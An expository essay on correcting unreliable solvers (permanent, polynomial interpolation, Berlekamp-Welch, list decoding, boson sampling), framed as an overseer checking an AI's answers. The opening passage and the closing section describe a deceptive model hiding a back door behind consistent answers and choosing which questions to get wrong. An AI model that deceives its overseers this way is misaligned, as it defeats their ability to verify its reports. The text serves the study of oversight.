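A model can mislead an overseer in the same way. Suppose a file contains a back door, and the model answers every question about the file as if it were reading a clean version. Its answers about what each function does, which inputs the file accepts and what the tests cover are all consistent with each other. A check that only compares these answers with each other can't distinguish this model from an honest one reading the clean file. To tell them apart, the overseer needs the true answer to at least one question on which the real file and the clean version differ, perhaps from reading part of the file itself.

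A few trusted answers can usually tell two linear functions apart because the functions differ on a large share of inputs. Sudan contrasts error-correcting codes, whose members are all far apart, with many graph properties, where the objects that satisfy the property are close together. Accounts of the world can also be close together. A false account that hides one back door might differ from the truth on only ten of a million questions, and trusted answers to a hundred random questions would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of the ten. The overseer would need trusted answers about the back door itself, or a way of asking questions so that one lie would change the answers to many other questions.

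## Correcting a solver for the permanent

The permanent of a square matrix is its determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. To compute it, choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for every possible choice. For an n by n matrix A, this is

per(A) = Σ a(1, π(1)) × a(2, π(2)) × … × a(n, π(n)),

where a(i, j) is the entry in row i and column j, and the sum runs over all n! orderings π of the columns. The matrix [[1, 2], [3, 4]], written row by row, has permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 and determinant 4 - 6 = -2.

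When every entry is 0 or 1, the permanent counts perfect matchings. Suppose the rows stand for workers, the columns for jobs, and a 1 means that the worker can do the job. Each product corresponds to one way of assigning the workers to different jobs, and it is 1 if every worker can do their assigned job and 0 otherwise. If the first worker can do jobs 1 and 2, the second can do all three jobs, and the third can do jobs 2 and 3, there are three ways to fill all the jobs, so the permanent is 3.

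Efficient methods can decide whether a perfect matching exists, but counting perfect matchings seems much harder. In *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*, Valiant (1979) defined #P, the class of problems that count solutions where a proposed solution is quick to check, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. He proved that computing the permanent of matrices of 0s and 1s is complete for #P, meaning that it belongs to the class and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

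Valiant's proof turns a formula into a matrix whose permanent is the number of ways to make the formula true, multiplied by a known power of 4. For example, "x or y or z" is true for seven of the eight combinations of truth values, and its matrix has permanent 7 × 4⁵ = 7,168. The matrix entries range from -1 to 3, and further steps reduce the problem to matrices of 0s and 1s.

Computing the determinant of an n by n matrix takes about n³ steps by the usual method. Computing the permanent takes about n × 2ⁿ steps with Herbert Ryser's formula, which Lipton and Regan (2011) discuss in *Valiant's Permanent Contributions*. For a 100 by 100 matrix, that is a million steps for the determinant and more than 10³² for the permanent. In the earlier examples, an overseer could do the arithmetic without the solver, only more slowly. It could not compute a large permanent on its own, but it can still correct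 a solver that gets most of them right.

### Lipton's procedure

The two-query corrector for determinants does not work here, because the permanent of a product is not generally the product of the permanents. The 2 by 2 matrix of 1s has permanent 2, but its square is a matrix of 2s, with permanent 8 instead of 4. Richard Lipton's corrector relies only on the fact that the permanent is a polynomial of degree n in the entries of the matrix. The overseer works in a finite field with more than n + 1 elements, such as the integers modulo a large enough prime. To find per(A), it takes these steps:

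1. Draw a matrix R whose entries are independent and uniformly random elements of the field.
2. Choose n + 1 different nonzero values of t, such as 1, 2, …, n + 1, and ask the solver for the permanent of A + tR for each one.
3. Find the polynomial in t, of degree at most n, that passes through all n + 1 answers.
4. Evaluate this polynomial at t = 0, which gives one vote.

Each entry of A + tR is linear in t, and the permanent is a sum of products of n entries, so per(A + tR) is a polynomial in t of degree at most n. Its value at t = 0 is per(A). Since n + 1 points determine such a polynomial, the vote is right whenever all the answers are right. With only n answers the overseer would learn nothing about per(A), because for every possible value at t = 0, some polynomial of degree at most n fits both that value and the n answers.

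Each query on its own is a uniformly random matrix. Multiplying by a fixed nonzero t rearranges the elements of the field, since dividing by t reverses it. So tR is uniformly random like R, and it stays uniformly random when A is added. This can fail when the modulus is not prime. For instance, 6 times any number is either 0 or 6 modulo 12, so A + 6R would reveal every entry of A modulo 6.

The overseer cannot query the solver at t = 0, because that query is A itself, and the solver might always be wrong on A. The overseer needs n + 1 nonzero values of t, so the field, which also contains 0, must have at least n + 2 elements. For 10 by 10 matrices, the smallest prime that works is 13.

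Working modulo a prime gives only the remainder of the permanent. To count matchings exactly, the overseer can combine the remainders from several primes. The permanent of a 10 by 10 matrix of 0s and 1s is at most 10!, or 3,628,800. The six primes from 13 to 31 multiply to more than 86 million, so the six remainders determine the permanent.

### A worked example modulo 11

Let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], and suppose the overseer draws R = [[5, 1], [2, 7]]. Then

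per(A + tR) = (1 + 5t)(4 + 7t) + (2 + t)(3 + 2t) = 10 + 34t + 37t²,

which is 10 + t + 4t² modulo 11. The overseer does not need to work out this polynomial, which for a large matrix would be as hard as finding the permanent. It sends the solver three matrices:

| t | A + tR modulo 11 | Permanent modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [[6, 3], [5, 0]] | 4 |
| 2 | [[0, 4], [7, 7]] | 6 |
| 3 | [[5, 5], [9, 3]] | 5 |

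The identity used earlier to test polynomials of degree 2 gives the value at 0 as three times the value at 1, minus three times the value at 2, plus the value at 3. Here that is 3 × 4 - 3 × 6 + 5 = -1, or 10 modulo 11, which is the permanent of A.

If the solver answers 7 instead of 6 at t = 2, the vote becomes 12 - 21 + 5 = -4, which is 7 modulo 11. The overseer cannot detect the error from these three answers, because some polynomial of degree at most 2 fits any three answers. A single wrong answer always makes the vote wrong, since the recovery rule multiplies each answer by a nonzero number. Two wrong answers can cancel out. If the solver also answered 8 instead of 5 at t = 3, the vote would be 10 again.

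### How accurate the solver must be

The solver has probability ε of being wrong on each of the n + 1 queries, so by the union bound the vote is wrong with probability at most (n + 1)ε. Each vote is therefore right at least two thirds of the time if ε is at most 1/(3(n + 1)), the limit that Rao (2024) gives in *Finite fields, Random self-reducibility of permanent, IP*. This limit is about 3% for 10 by 10 matrices and 0.33% for 100 by 100 matrices.

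At that limit, by Hoeffding's bound, 83 votes are enough to reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 1%, and 249 votes are enough to reduce it to one in a million. For a 100 by 100 matrix, 249 votes take 25,149 queries. If the solver's error rate is 0.1% instead, 44 votes and 4,444 queries are enough for the same one-in-a-million chance. The overseer can make each query by adding R to the previous one, so each vote requires only about a million additions and a weighted sum of 101 answers.

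The union bound can be exact for one matrix and too high for another. Suppose a solver for 2 by 2 matrices modulo 11 adds 1 to the permanent whenever the top-left entry is 1, and is otherwise right. Its error rate is 1/11, just below the limit of 1/9 for this size. It always gives the wrong answer when asked directly about the matrix A in the example, whose top-left entry is 1. In the corrector, the top-left entry of each query is 1 + tr, where r is the top-left entry of R. This equals 1 only if r is 0, so each vote is right with probability 10/11.

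For a matrix with 5 in the top-left corner, this solver's direct answer is right. But three of the eleven values of r (6, 7 and 9) put a 1 in the corner of one of the queries, so the vote is wrong 3/11 of the time, the most the union bound allows. A single vote can therefore be less reliable than asking directly when the solver is right about the chosen matrix. The overseer doesn't know whether the solver is right about it, but a majority of many votes is reliable either way.

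Two queries together reveal A, because 2(A + R) − (A + 2R) = A. The procedure therefore depends on the solver being fixed, an assumption Christiano (2009) also makes in *Advanced Complexity Theory Lecture 16*.

### Other polynomials, and hiding data

The same procedure works for any polynomial f of degree at most d, in any number of variables, over a field with at least d + 2 elements. To find f(x), the overseer draws a random point y, asks the solver for f(x + ty) at d + 1 nonzero values of t, and interpolates to t = 0. Zhao (2007), in *Complexity of Computation Lecture 16*, proves that each vote is right at least two thirds of the time, for every x, if the solver's error rate is at most 1/(3(d + 1)). The number of variables does not affect the number of queries, so a vote on the permanent of a 100 by 100 matrix, which has 10,000 variables but degree 100, takes only 101 queries.

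*Locally Random Reductions* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1997) describes Beaver and Feigenbaum's original construction for hiding data. It lets a computer with a private question of m bits find the value of any yes-or-no function at that question by querying m + 1 servers that do not communicate. The query to each server reveals only the length of the question. The method works for every such function because each one can be extended to a polynomial of degree at most m. But the servers have to evaluate that polynomial, which may be harder than evaluating the original function.

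The same property of the queries can both hide data and help correct errors. If a query is uniformly random whatever x is, it reveals nothing about x to a server that receives only that query, and a solver's chance of answering it wrongly does not depend on x.

Beaver and colleagues also show how to hide x from several servers that share their queries, by replacing the straight line x + ty with a random curve of degree s through x. Any s of the queries are then independent and uniformly random, but the number of queries rises from d + 1 to ds + 1. For a 10 by 10 permanent, a curve of degree 2 needs 21 queries instead of 11, and no two of them together reveal anything about A. If the overseer uses these queries for correction, the union bound lowers the permitted error rate from 1/33 to 1/63.

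### If some permanents are hard, many are

Lipton's procedure also shows that the permanent cannot be hard only on rare matrices. If an efficient solver were right on all but 1/(3(n + 1)) of the n by n matrices over a large enough field, the corrector would turn it into an efficient randomized algorithm for every matrix. Since the permanent is complete for #P, every counting problem in #P would then have an efficient randomized algorithm. So if no such algorithm exists for the permanent, every efficient solver must be wrong on more than 1/(3(n + 1)) of the matrices for infinitely many sizes n.

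For many other problems, a solver can have a low error rate and still fail on the hard cases. Christiano gives the example of a distribution over logical formulas in which almost none can be made true, so a solver that always answers "unsatisfiable" is nearly always right. No such shortcut works for the permanent over a large field. Hunter, Kwan and Sauermann (2026), in *Permanents of Random Matrices over Finite Fields*, prove that over a field with q elements, where q is odd, a random n × n matrix with n at least 3 has permanent 0 with probability between 1/q and 1/q + C/q³, for some constant C. A solver that always answers 0 is therefore almost always wrong when q is large.

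In Christiano's version, the average-case problem is to find the permanent of a random matrix modulo a random prime, which determines the field. A solver could have a low error rate over all primes together and still be wrong on every matrix for a few of them. Goldreich and Rothblum (2018) point out in *Counting t-cliques* that Lipton's proof implicitly assumes that the size of the matrix determines the field, and that later work dealt with this. The overseer can also draw its primes at random. If the solver's error rate over all primes and matrices is 0.03%, at most 1% of the primes can have an error rate above the limit for 10 by 10 matrices.

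The field must also grow with the matrix. Modulo 3, t has only two nonzero values, too few even for a 2 by 2 matrix. Ghasemi, Gross and Kopparty (2025) write in *Permanental rank versus determinantal rank of random matrices over finite fields* that nobody knows whether finding the permanent modulo a fixed prime is still hard when the solver has to be right on only 99% of matrices. Modulo 2, the permanent is easy to find for every matrix because plus and minus signs make no difference, so it equals the determinant.

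None of this proves that the permanent is hard for any matrix. Valiant conjectured that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the conjecture about four hours apart in November 2026, as 张 reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). The proofs don't rule out a fast computer program for the permanent. A circuit of this kind must work for whatever numbers it receives, while an ordinary program can manipulate the 0s and 1s of its input in any way, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains.

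Some counting problems have also proved easier than researchers expected. OpenAI has refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. According to Kozma (2026), in *Faster #PPM from faster #3SAT*, a refutation of this kind also implies a way to count the solutions of a 3-SAT formula in less than exponential time. The improvement is small, and the method is still far from polynomial time.

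Researchers still use Lipton's argument to relate average cases to worst cases. *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) calls the random self-reducibility of low-degree polynomials the central tool for such results, and its definition of average-case hardness covers randomized and quantum solvers. For these solvers, the error rate is taken over both the random choice of question and the solver's own randomness.

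For large matrices, the basic procedure requires a very accurate solver. At n = 1,000, the solver's error rate can be at most about one in 3,000, because a single wrong answer among 1,001 can make a vote wrong. Later correctors query more points on each line and use the extra answers to correct the wrong ones, so the error rate they tolerate need not shrink as the matrix grows.

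## How many wrong answers a corrector can survive

Lipton's procedure uses only enough answers to determine a polynomial, so a single wrong answer makes the result wrong. An overseer who asks for more answers can recover the right result even when some are wrong, because the right answers all lie on one low-degree polynomial. If enough answers are right, no other low-degree polynomial fits as many of them.

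Suppose the overseer asks about N points on a line and at most e of the answers are wrong. The true polynomial, of degree d, fits at least N - e of them. If a second polynomial of degree d also fitted at least N - e of them, the two would agree on at least N - 2e points. But two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so no second polynomial can exist if N - 2e is at least d + 1. The N answers therefore determine the polynomial as long as at most (N - d - 1)/2 of them are wrong.

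In the example modulo 11, the permanents of A + tR for t = 1 to 7 are 4, 6, 5, 1, 5, 6 and 4. The polynomial has degree 2, so seven answers are enough to determine it even if two are wrong. Suppose the solver answers 7 instead of 6 at t = 2, and 0 instead of 5 at t = 5. The overseer could look for the polynomial by leaving out each pair of answers in turn, since there are only 21 pairs. With 300 answers and 99 errors, there would be more than 10⁸⁰ combinations to try.

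### Locating the errors

Elwyn Berlekamp and Lloyd Welch patented a much faster method in 1986, which Trevisan (2004), in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, explains and proves correct. It uses an error-locating polynomial E(t), which is zero wherever the solver's answer is wrong. Here that is (t - 2)(t - 5). Let h(t) be the true polynomial and y the solver's answer at t. At every queried point,

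y × E(t) = h(t) × E(t),

because either y equals h(t) or E(t) is zero. The right-hand side is itself a polynomial, M(t), of degree at most d + e.

The overseer knows neither E nor M, but each answer gives it an equation, M(t) = y × E(t), that is linear in their unknown coefficients. In the example, E has two unknown coefficients, since its leading coefficient can be set to 1, and M has five. Seven answers give seven equations, and solving them modulo 11 gives

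E(t) = t² + 4t + 10 and M(t) = 4t⁴ + 6t³ + 10t² + 6t + 1.

Dividing M by E gives 4t² + t + 10, which is the true polynomial. Its value at t = 0 is 10, the permanent of A. The zeros of E, at 2 and 5, show which answers were wrong.

If there are fewer errors than the method allows for, the equations have several solutions, but all of them give the same quotient. If E′ and M′ are a second solution, then M × E′ and M′ × E both equal y × E × E′ at every queried point. The two products have degree at most d + 2e, which is less than N, and they agree at N points, so they are the same polynomial, and M/E equals M′/E′. Solving the equations takes about N³ steps. For 5,000 answers that is about 10¹¹ steps, far fewer than the 10³² needed to compute a 100 by 100 permanent directly.

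A third error can defeat the method in this example. The polynomial 5t² + 9t + 1 agrees with the true one at t = 1 and t = 2. If the solver also gives this polynomial's values at t = 3, 4 and 5, which are 7, 7 and 6, then the false polynomial fits five of the seven answers and the true one fits only four. The overseer would then conclude that the permanent is 1.

### One quarter on a line, nearly one half on a curve

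A solver with error rate ε gets εN of the N answers wrong on average, because each query is uniformly random. The errors on a particular line may be much more numerous than that, since the points on a line are related to each other. Markov's inequality limits how often this can happen. It holds that a quantity that is never negative, and averages m, reaches k or more with probability at most m/k. A vote fails only if at least (N - d)/2 answers are wrong, so the chance of failure is at most

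εN ÷ (N - d)/2 = 2ε ÷ (1 - d/N).

A majority vote needs each run's chance of error to be below one half, so ε, the fraction of wrong answers, must be below (1 - d/N)/4. For any fixed degree d, this limit approaches 1/4 as N grows. *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) introduced this kind of corrector.

A modest number of extra queries lets a corrector tolerate a much higher error rate. Trevisan's version queries 3d points and is right at least three quarters of the time if the error rate ε is below 1/12. For a 100 by 100 permanent, that means 300 queries per vote and a tolerated error rate of about 8%. Plain interpolation uses 101 queries, but for the same reliability it needs an error rate of at most 0.25%.

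The limit of 1/4 comes from the correction method itself, not just from the proof. Every matrix other than A lies on exactly one line through A, so a solver could be wrong on just over half of the points on half of these lines and right everywhere else. Its error rate would be only about 1/4, but half of the votes on A could fail.

The overseer can prevent errors from bunching in this way by using one of Beaver and colleagues' random curves of degree 2, on which any two queries are independent. It draws two random matrices, R and S, and asks about A + tR + t²S for N nonzero values of t. The correct answers follow a polynomial in t of degree 2d, so the overseer can correct up to (N - 2d - 1)/2 errors.

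Because the queries are independent in pairs, the variance of the number of errors is Nε(1 - ε), the same as for fully independent queries. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how often the number of errors strays far from its average. The chance that a vote fails is at most

Nε(1 - ε) ÷ (N/2 - d - εN)².

The numerator grows like N and the denominator like N², so for any ε below 1/2 the chance of failure approaches zero as N grows. Suppose a solver for 100 by 100 permanents is wrong 40% of the time. With 5,000 queries, the overseer expects 2,000 errors and can correct up to 2,399. Failure therefore requires at least 400 more errors than expected. The variance is 1,200, so the chance of failure is at most 1,200/400², or 0.75%, without repeating the procedure. Gemmell and Sudan (1992) reached this limit of nearly one half in *Highly resilient correctors for polynomials*, and Yekhanin's *Locally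 Decodable Codes* gives compact proofs for both lines and curves.

For a polynomial of degree 100, these bounds guarantee that more than half of the votes are right if the error rate is below the following limits:

| Queries per vote | Random line | Random curve |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.5% | not possible |
| 300 | 16.7% | 13.8% |
| 1,000 | 22.5% | 37.8% |
| 10,000 | 24.8% | 48.3% |

The line does better than the curve at 300 queries because the curve doubles the degree, which uses up most of its spare answers. Both methods need a field with more than N elements. For permanents, the overseer can choose a larger prime, provided the solver is also accurate modulo that prime.

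### Why one half is a barrier

Suppose f and g are different low-degree polynomials over a large field, so they disagree on almost every input. Someone builds a solver by tossing a coin for each input in advance and using f's value as the answer on heads and g's value on tails. This solver is wrong on about half the inputs whether the true function is f or g. It gives the same answers in both cases, so no corrector can tell which function is the true one, however many queries it makes.

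Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan (2018), in *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids*, state the general rule that a corrector can tolerate an error rate of δ only if any two different functions in the family differ on at least a fraction 2δ of inputs. The limit on δ is therefore lower when the functions are closer together. Two different linear functions from bit strings to single bits differ on exactly half of inputs, so the limit for them is 1/4. The simple two-query corrector for linear functions works up to that limit.

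Functions can be far apart and still be hard to correct. Bafna and colleagues consider linear functions whose inputs are strings of 0s and 1s but whose values are real numbers. These also differ from each other on at least half of all inputs, but no corrector with a fixed number of queries works for every input length. This is because adding a random string to x, as ordinary numbers, can produce entries other than 0 and 1, so the usual way of hiding x is not available. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) gives a corrector that tolerates error rates up to nearly 1/4, with a number of queries that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the input length.

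### Recovering a list instead of one function

Beyond the barrier, the overseer can still use list decoding to recover a short list of functions that includes the true one. For example, suppose the true function is a linear function from bit strings to single bits, and the solver is right 60% of the time. In Raskhodnikova's proof for the linearity test, each linear function has a weight, and one that matches the solver 60% of the time has a weight of 0.2, whose square is 0.04. The squares of all the weights add up to 1, so at most 25 linear functions can match the solver this well.

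Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a fast way to list the candidates for f in 1989. The two-query corrector computes each vote for f(z) from the solver's answers at z + r and r. Each answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, so up to 80% of the votes can be wrong. Goldreich and Levin's method guesses f(r) instead of asking the solver for it, so each vote relies on only one answer that could be wrong.

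The overseer might draw 10 random strings and consider all 1,024 ways of guessing f's values on them. Since f is linear, each set of guesses determines f's values on all 1,023 sums of one or more of these strings. Each sum serves as an r and gives one vote on f(z). Any two of the sums are independent, so Chebyshev's inequality applies again. If the guesses are right, the majority vote is wrong at most 2.4% of the time. The overseer doesn't know which guesses are right, so it keeps all 1,024 resulting versions of f. One of them is very likely to be right on nearly every question, and the ordinary linear corrector can repair its remaining errors. The overseer then compares each repaired version with the solver on a random sample, which cuts the list to about 25.

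For polynomials on a line, Madhu Sudan's list decoder replaces the error-locating polynomial with a polynomial Q(t, y) in two variables that is zero whenever t is a queried point and y is the answer there. If half of the answers come from a polynomial p₁ and half from p₂, one such Q is (y - p₁(t))(y - p₂(t)), and factoring it gives both. In general, if a polynomial p fits many of the answers, then Q(t, p(t)) is a polynomial in t alone that is zero at every point where p fits. If it has more zeros than its degree allows, it is zero everywhere, so y - p(t) is a factor of Q.

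According to Trevisan, this method finds every polynomial that fits more than √(2N(d + 1)) of the N answers, and Venkatesan Guruswami and Sudan lowered the requirement to √(N(d + 1)). With 10,000 answers and degree 100, the original method needs about 14% of the answers to be right and lists at most 14 polynomials. The improved method needs about 10% to be right, and unique decoding needs just over half.

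A line covers only a small part of the domain of a function with many variables. In *Learning Polynomials with Queries*, Goldreich, Rubinfeld and Sudan extended Goldreich and Levin's method to polynomials in many variables, but its running time is exponential in the degree. Even writing out a polynomial of degree 100 in 10,000 variables would be impractical. In *Improved Low Degree Testing* (1997), Arora and Sudan instead produce a list of programs. If the solver is right on a fraction δ of inputs, the list's length is proportional to 1/δ, and with high probability one of the programs is correct on every input.

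Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan simplified the construction in *Pseudorandom Generators without the XOR Lemma* (2001). Each program contains a random reference point z and a possible value v of the function at z. To answer a question x, the program queries the solver along the line through x and z, lists the polynomials that fit, and picks the one that equals v at z. If v is the true value, the program is right for nearly every x, and an ordinary corrector can repair the rest.

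### Choosing from the list

An overseer who knows the true value at one random point can use it to choose the right program. Two different polynomials of degree 100 over a field of a million elements agree on at most one input in 10,000. If the list has 14 polynomials, the chance that any of the other 13 agrees with the true one at a random point is at most 0.13%. The trusted answer can be for any random input rather than for the question the overseer cares about.

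Without a trusted answer, the overseer has to use something else it knows about the function to choose a program from the list. Trevisan and Vadhan argue in *Pseudorandomness and Average-case Complexity via Uniform Reductions* that no method can make this choice for every function and every solver, since that would amount to decoding past the barrier. They use program checkers, which exist only for some problems. A checker decides whether a program's answer to one question is right by asking the same program further questions. The overseer can run the checker on each program in the list and accept the first answer that passes. A program that is right everywhere will pass, and a wrong answer will almost always fail, whichever program gave it.

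The permanent of a large matrix is also a weighted sum of the permanents of smaller ones. Cai, Pavan and Sivakumar (1999), in *On the Hardness of Permanent*, use this property to correct solvers that are almost always wrong. The solver needs to be right on only a 1/poly(n) fraction of matrices, meaning a fraction, such as 1/n², that shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If an efficient solver does this well at every size, their method can efficiently compute the permanent of every matrix. Ghasemi and colleagues trace how the error rate tolerated for permanents rose from Lipton's 1/poly(n) to a constant, then to nearly 1/2, and then to nearly 1 in this result.

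To find the permanent of an n by n matrix, the overseer draws a random curve through the n smaller matrices that the permanent depends on. List decoding gives a few candidates for the permanent along the curve. The overseer picks a point on the curve where all the candidates differ. This point is a matrix of size n - 1, and the overseer uses its permanent to identify the right candidate. The overseer finds that permanent the same way, down to a 1 by 1 matrix, whose permanent is its only entry. The field must be larger than the inverse of the solver's success rate, since otherwise a solver that always answers 0 could match that rate.

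### Errors that fall in random places

These limits all apply when an adversary can choose where the solver is wrong. Correction is possible for many more problems if the errors fall at random. In *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory*, Nareddy and Mishra (2025) start with a complete table of right answers, choose a random fraction of the entries, and let an adversary change those entries in any way. They prove that an efficient procedure can recover every answer, with a very small chance of failure, even if nearly half of the entries are wrong. Their result covers many standard NP-complete problems, including whether a logical formula can be made true and whether a graph contains a clique (a group of points all connected to each other) of a given size.

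The procedure relies on the fact that renumbering the points of a graph doesn't change the size of its largest clique. The overseer can therefore ask about many renumbered copies and take the majority answer. If a graph is so symmetric that it has few distinct copies, the overseer can work out the answer directly.

For example, there are about 10⁵⁷ graphs on 20 numbered points, and most have about 2 × 10¹⁸ distinct copies. Suppose a random 40% of the entries in the table are wrong. By Hoeffding's bound, the majority over 10,000 copies is wrong with probability at most e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, so the method almost certainly works for all graphs with that many copies at once. An adversary who could choose which entries are wrong could make the majority for one graph wrong every time by changing only the entries for its copies, which are less than one entry in 10³⁸.

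Nareddy and Mishra give an example of how far errors can be from random. Almost no random graph on n points contains a clique of n/2 points, so a solver that always answers "no" when asked whether a graph has one has a very low error rate. Their procedure can correct random errors on this problem, but it can't correct this solver, because the solver is wrong on exactly the graphs that contain such a clique. A deceptive model could choose which questions to get wrong, and an honest model's mistakes may also cluster in subjects where it is weak. An overseer who relied on limits for random errors would be assuming that neither happens.

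### An AI that is honest 99%, 60% or 10% of the time

Suppose an overseer could turn questions for an AI into random questions whose true answers lie on a polynomial of degree 100 over a large field. Suppose also that the AI gives the true answer whenever it is honest, and that its answers are fixed in advance.

An AI that is honest on 99% of questions is well within the limit for lines. With 300 queries per vote, each vote fails at most 3% of the time, and the majority of five votes fails less than 0.03% of the time. These bounds hold even if the dishonest 1% includes every question that matters.

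If the AI is honest 60% of the time, lines are no longer enough, but the curve with 5,000 queries still gives the true answer more than 99% of the time. This works even if all the dishonest answers support one false account, because the true polynomial still fits more answers than the false one. The method depends on each question having many possible answers and on different polynomials being far apart. If the answers were single bits given by a linear function, an error rate of 40% would exceed the 1/4 barrier, and the overseer might be left with as many as 25 candidates.

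If only 10% of the answers are correct and the other 90% all fit one false polynomial, an ordinary corrector returns the false polynomial's value with high probability, and repeating the procedure makes the overseer more confident in that value. The dishonest answers could also be divided among nine false polynomials, each fitting as many answers as the true one. In both cases, list decoding can still produce a short list that includes the true polynomial, and one trusted answer to a random question would almost certainly identify it. This check would not work for the back door described earlier, where the true and false accounts differed on only ten questions in a million.

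## Correcting answers that are only approximately right

The limits on wrong answers count every answer as either right or wrong, and the exact methods treat an error in the last decimal place like any other. But real solvers round numbers, estimate them or hedge. Coppersmith's solver, for example, rounds x to the nearest multiple of 3. By the exact standard it is far from every linear function, but its answers are always within 1 of x, which is accurate enough for an overseer who wants x to within 1.

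Let δ now be the largest error the overseer accepts in an answer, and ε the fraction of questions on which the solver's error exceeds δ.

### Linear functions and the median

The overseer can adapt the two-query corrector for linear functions just by taking the median vote instead of the majority vote. Good votes now vary slightly from round to round, so there may be no majority. If the solver's answers at x + r and r are each within δ of the truth, their difference, which is the vote for that round, is within 2δ of f(x). If more than half of the votes are within 2δ of f(x), the median is too, because a median outside that range would put at least half of the votes outside it.

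For example, suppose f(x) = x/7 and the solver rounds to one decimal place, so δ is 0.05. The overseer wants f(10), which is about 1.43. With r = 25, it subtracts the solver's answer for f(25), 3.6, from its answer for f(35), 5.0, and gets 1.4. With r = 4, 8 and 3, it gets 1.4, 1.5 and 1.5. If a badly wrong answer makes a fifth vote 90, the median of the five is 1.5, which is within 2δ of the truth, while their average is about 19.

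The number of votes needed is the same as for exact answers, since it depends only on how likely each vote is to be good. More votes reduce the chance of a bad result, but they do not lower the guaranteed error below 2δ. The recovery rule can also affect the error. If the solver overstates every answer by δ, the errors cancel when the overseer subtracts one answer from the other, but they add up to 2δ when it adds the answers at r and x - r.

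### Polynomials and extrapolation

Small errors in the answers can grow enormously when the overseer corrects a polynomial. For degree 2, the recovery rule gives the three answers weights of 3, -3 and 1, so if each answer is off by up to δ, the result can be off by 7δ. For degree d, the weights are binomial coefficients with alternating signs, and their absolute values add up to 2ᵈ⁺¹ - 1. At degree 20 the error can grow 2,097,151-fold, so guaranteeing a result within 0.01 of the truth requires each answer to be within about five billionths of its true value. At degree 100 the factor is about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

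This worst case requires the errors to have alternating signs that match the weights. But even with random, unrelated errors, the typical error grows about 730,000-fold at degree 20. Taking the median of many votes does not guarantee a better result, because every vote may have a large error.

Most of this growth occurs because all the queries are on one side of the chosen question, x. If the overseer instead uses 22 points, at t = 1 to 11 and t = -1 to -11, the error for a degree-20 polynomial grows at most about fivefold. This requires the solver to be accurate on both sides of x. If x lies outside the range where the solver is reliable, the overseer has to extrapolate.

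### Approximate permanents and quantum experiments

Researchers face this problem when they try to prove that certain quantum experiments are hard to simulate on a classical computer. In boson sampling, an experimenter sends n identical photons through a random optical network and records where they come out. The probability of each outcome depends on the squared absolute value of the permanent of an n by n matrix. In a large enough network, the entries of this matrix are close to independent random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

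Scott Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov showed how a fast classical program for sampling these outcomes could be used to estimate most of their probabilities. They conjectured that estimating these probabilities is #P-hard, meaning that a method for doing so could be used to solve every problem in #P. They also conjectured anti-concentration, which roughly means that these permanents are rarely much smaller than their typical size. If both conjectures hold, no fast classical program can sample these outcomes even approximately, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of ever larger complexity classes built on NP, and most researchers believe it does not collapse.

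*Exponential improvements to the average-case hardness of BosonSampling* (Bouland, Datta and colleagues, 2024) explains how researchers have tried to prove the first conjecture with Lipton's argument. Let W be an n × n matrix whose permanent is hard to find and R a random Gaussian matrix, and let A(t) = (1 - t)R + tW. The squared permanent of A(t) is a polynomial in t of degree 2n. When t is very small, A(t) is almost a Gaussian matrix, so a solver that works on most Gaussian matrices can estimate its squared permanent. At t = 1, A(t) is W. The overseer therefore has to extrapolate to t = 1 from values of t between 0 and some small number Δ, which multiplies the error by roughly (1/Δ)²ⁿ. If Δ is 1/n, the factor for ten photons (n = 10) is about 10²⁰.

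A solver may also be badly wrong on a few matrices, so the overseer must handle small errors in every answer and large errors in some. *Noise and the frontier of quantum supremacy* (2021) calls it unlikely that any polynomial-time method can interpolate under both kinds of error. Its proof uses a black box that solves NP problems, which a hardness proof can assume but an overseer with an ordinary computer doesn't have. *Quantum advantage from random geometrically-two-local Hamiltonian dynamics* (2025) has since given an algorithm for interpolating noisy values when a small fraction of them are wrong.

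Successive proofs have shown that estimating the probabilities is #P-hard for larger and larger errors:

| Proof | Error for which estimation is #P-hard |
|---|---|
| Aaronson and Arkhipov | exp(-O(n⁴)) |
| *Noise and the frontier of quantum supremacy* | exp(-6n log n - O(n)) |
| Krovi | exp(-4n log n - O(n)) |
| Bouland and colleagues | exp(-n log n - n - O(nᶜ)) for any c > 0 |
| Needed for the conjecture | exp(-n log n - n - O(log n)) |

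The error in the last row is close to a typical outcome's probability. For 20 photons, that probability is about 10⁻³⁵, while Krovi's result covers errors of about 10⁻¹⁰⁴, ignoring the O(n) term.

Bouland and colleagues improved on Krovi by avoiding extrapolation. They hide a much smaller hard matrix inside a large random one, which lowers the degree of the polynomial to about nᶜ. They then recover the hard permanent from one of the polynomial's coefficients. The smaller matrix is still hard because n is only a fixed power of its size. Their proof assumes anti-concentration and, unlike earlier proofs, requires W to have negative entries. This requirement matters because a fast algorithm can estimate the permanent of any matrix without negative entries to within a small percentage, so a proof that worked equally well for such matrices could not establish the conjecture.

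Random circuit sampling, in which a quantum computer applies random operations to n quantum bits, has a similar gap. According to *Quantum Computational Advantage via High-Dimensional Gaussian Boson Sampling* (2021), ordinary interpolation for a circuit with m operations proves hardness only for errors of 2 to the power -O(m³), rather than the required errors of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Bouland and colleagues' method comes within a factor of 2 to the power O(nᶜ) of that target. In July 2026, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) still listed the remaining gap as an open question.

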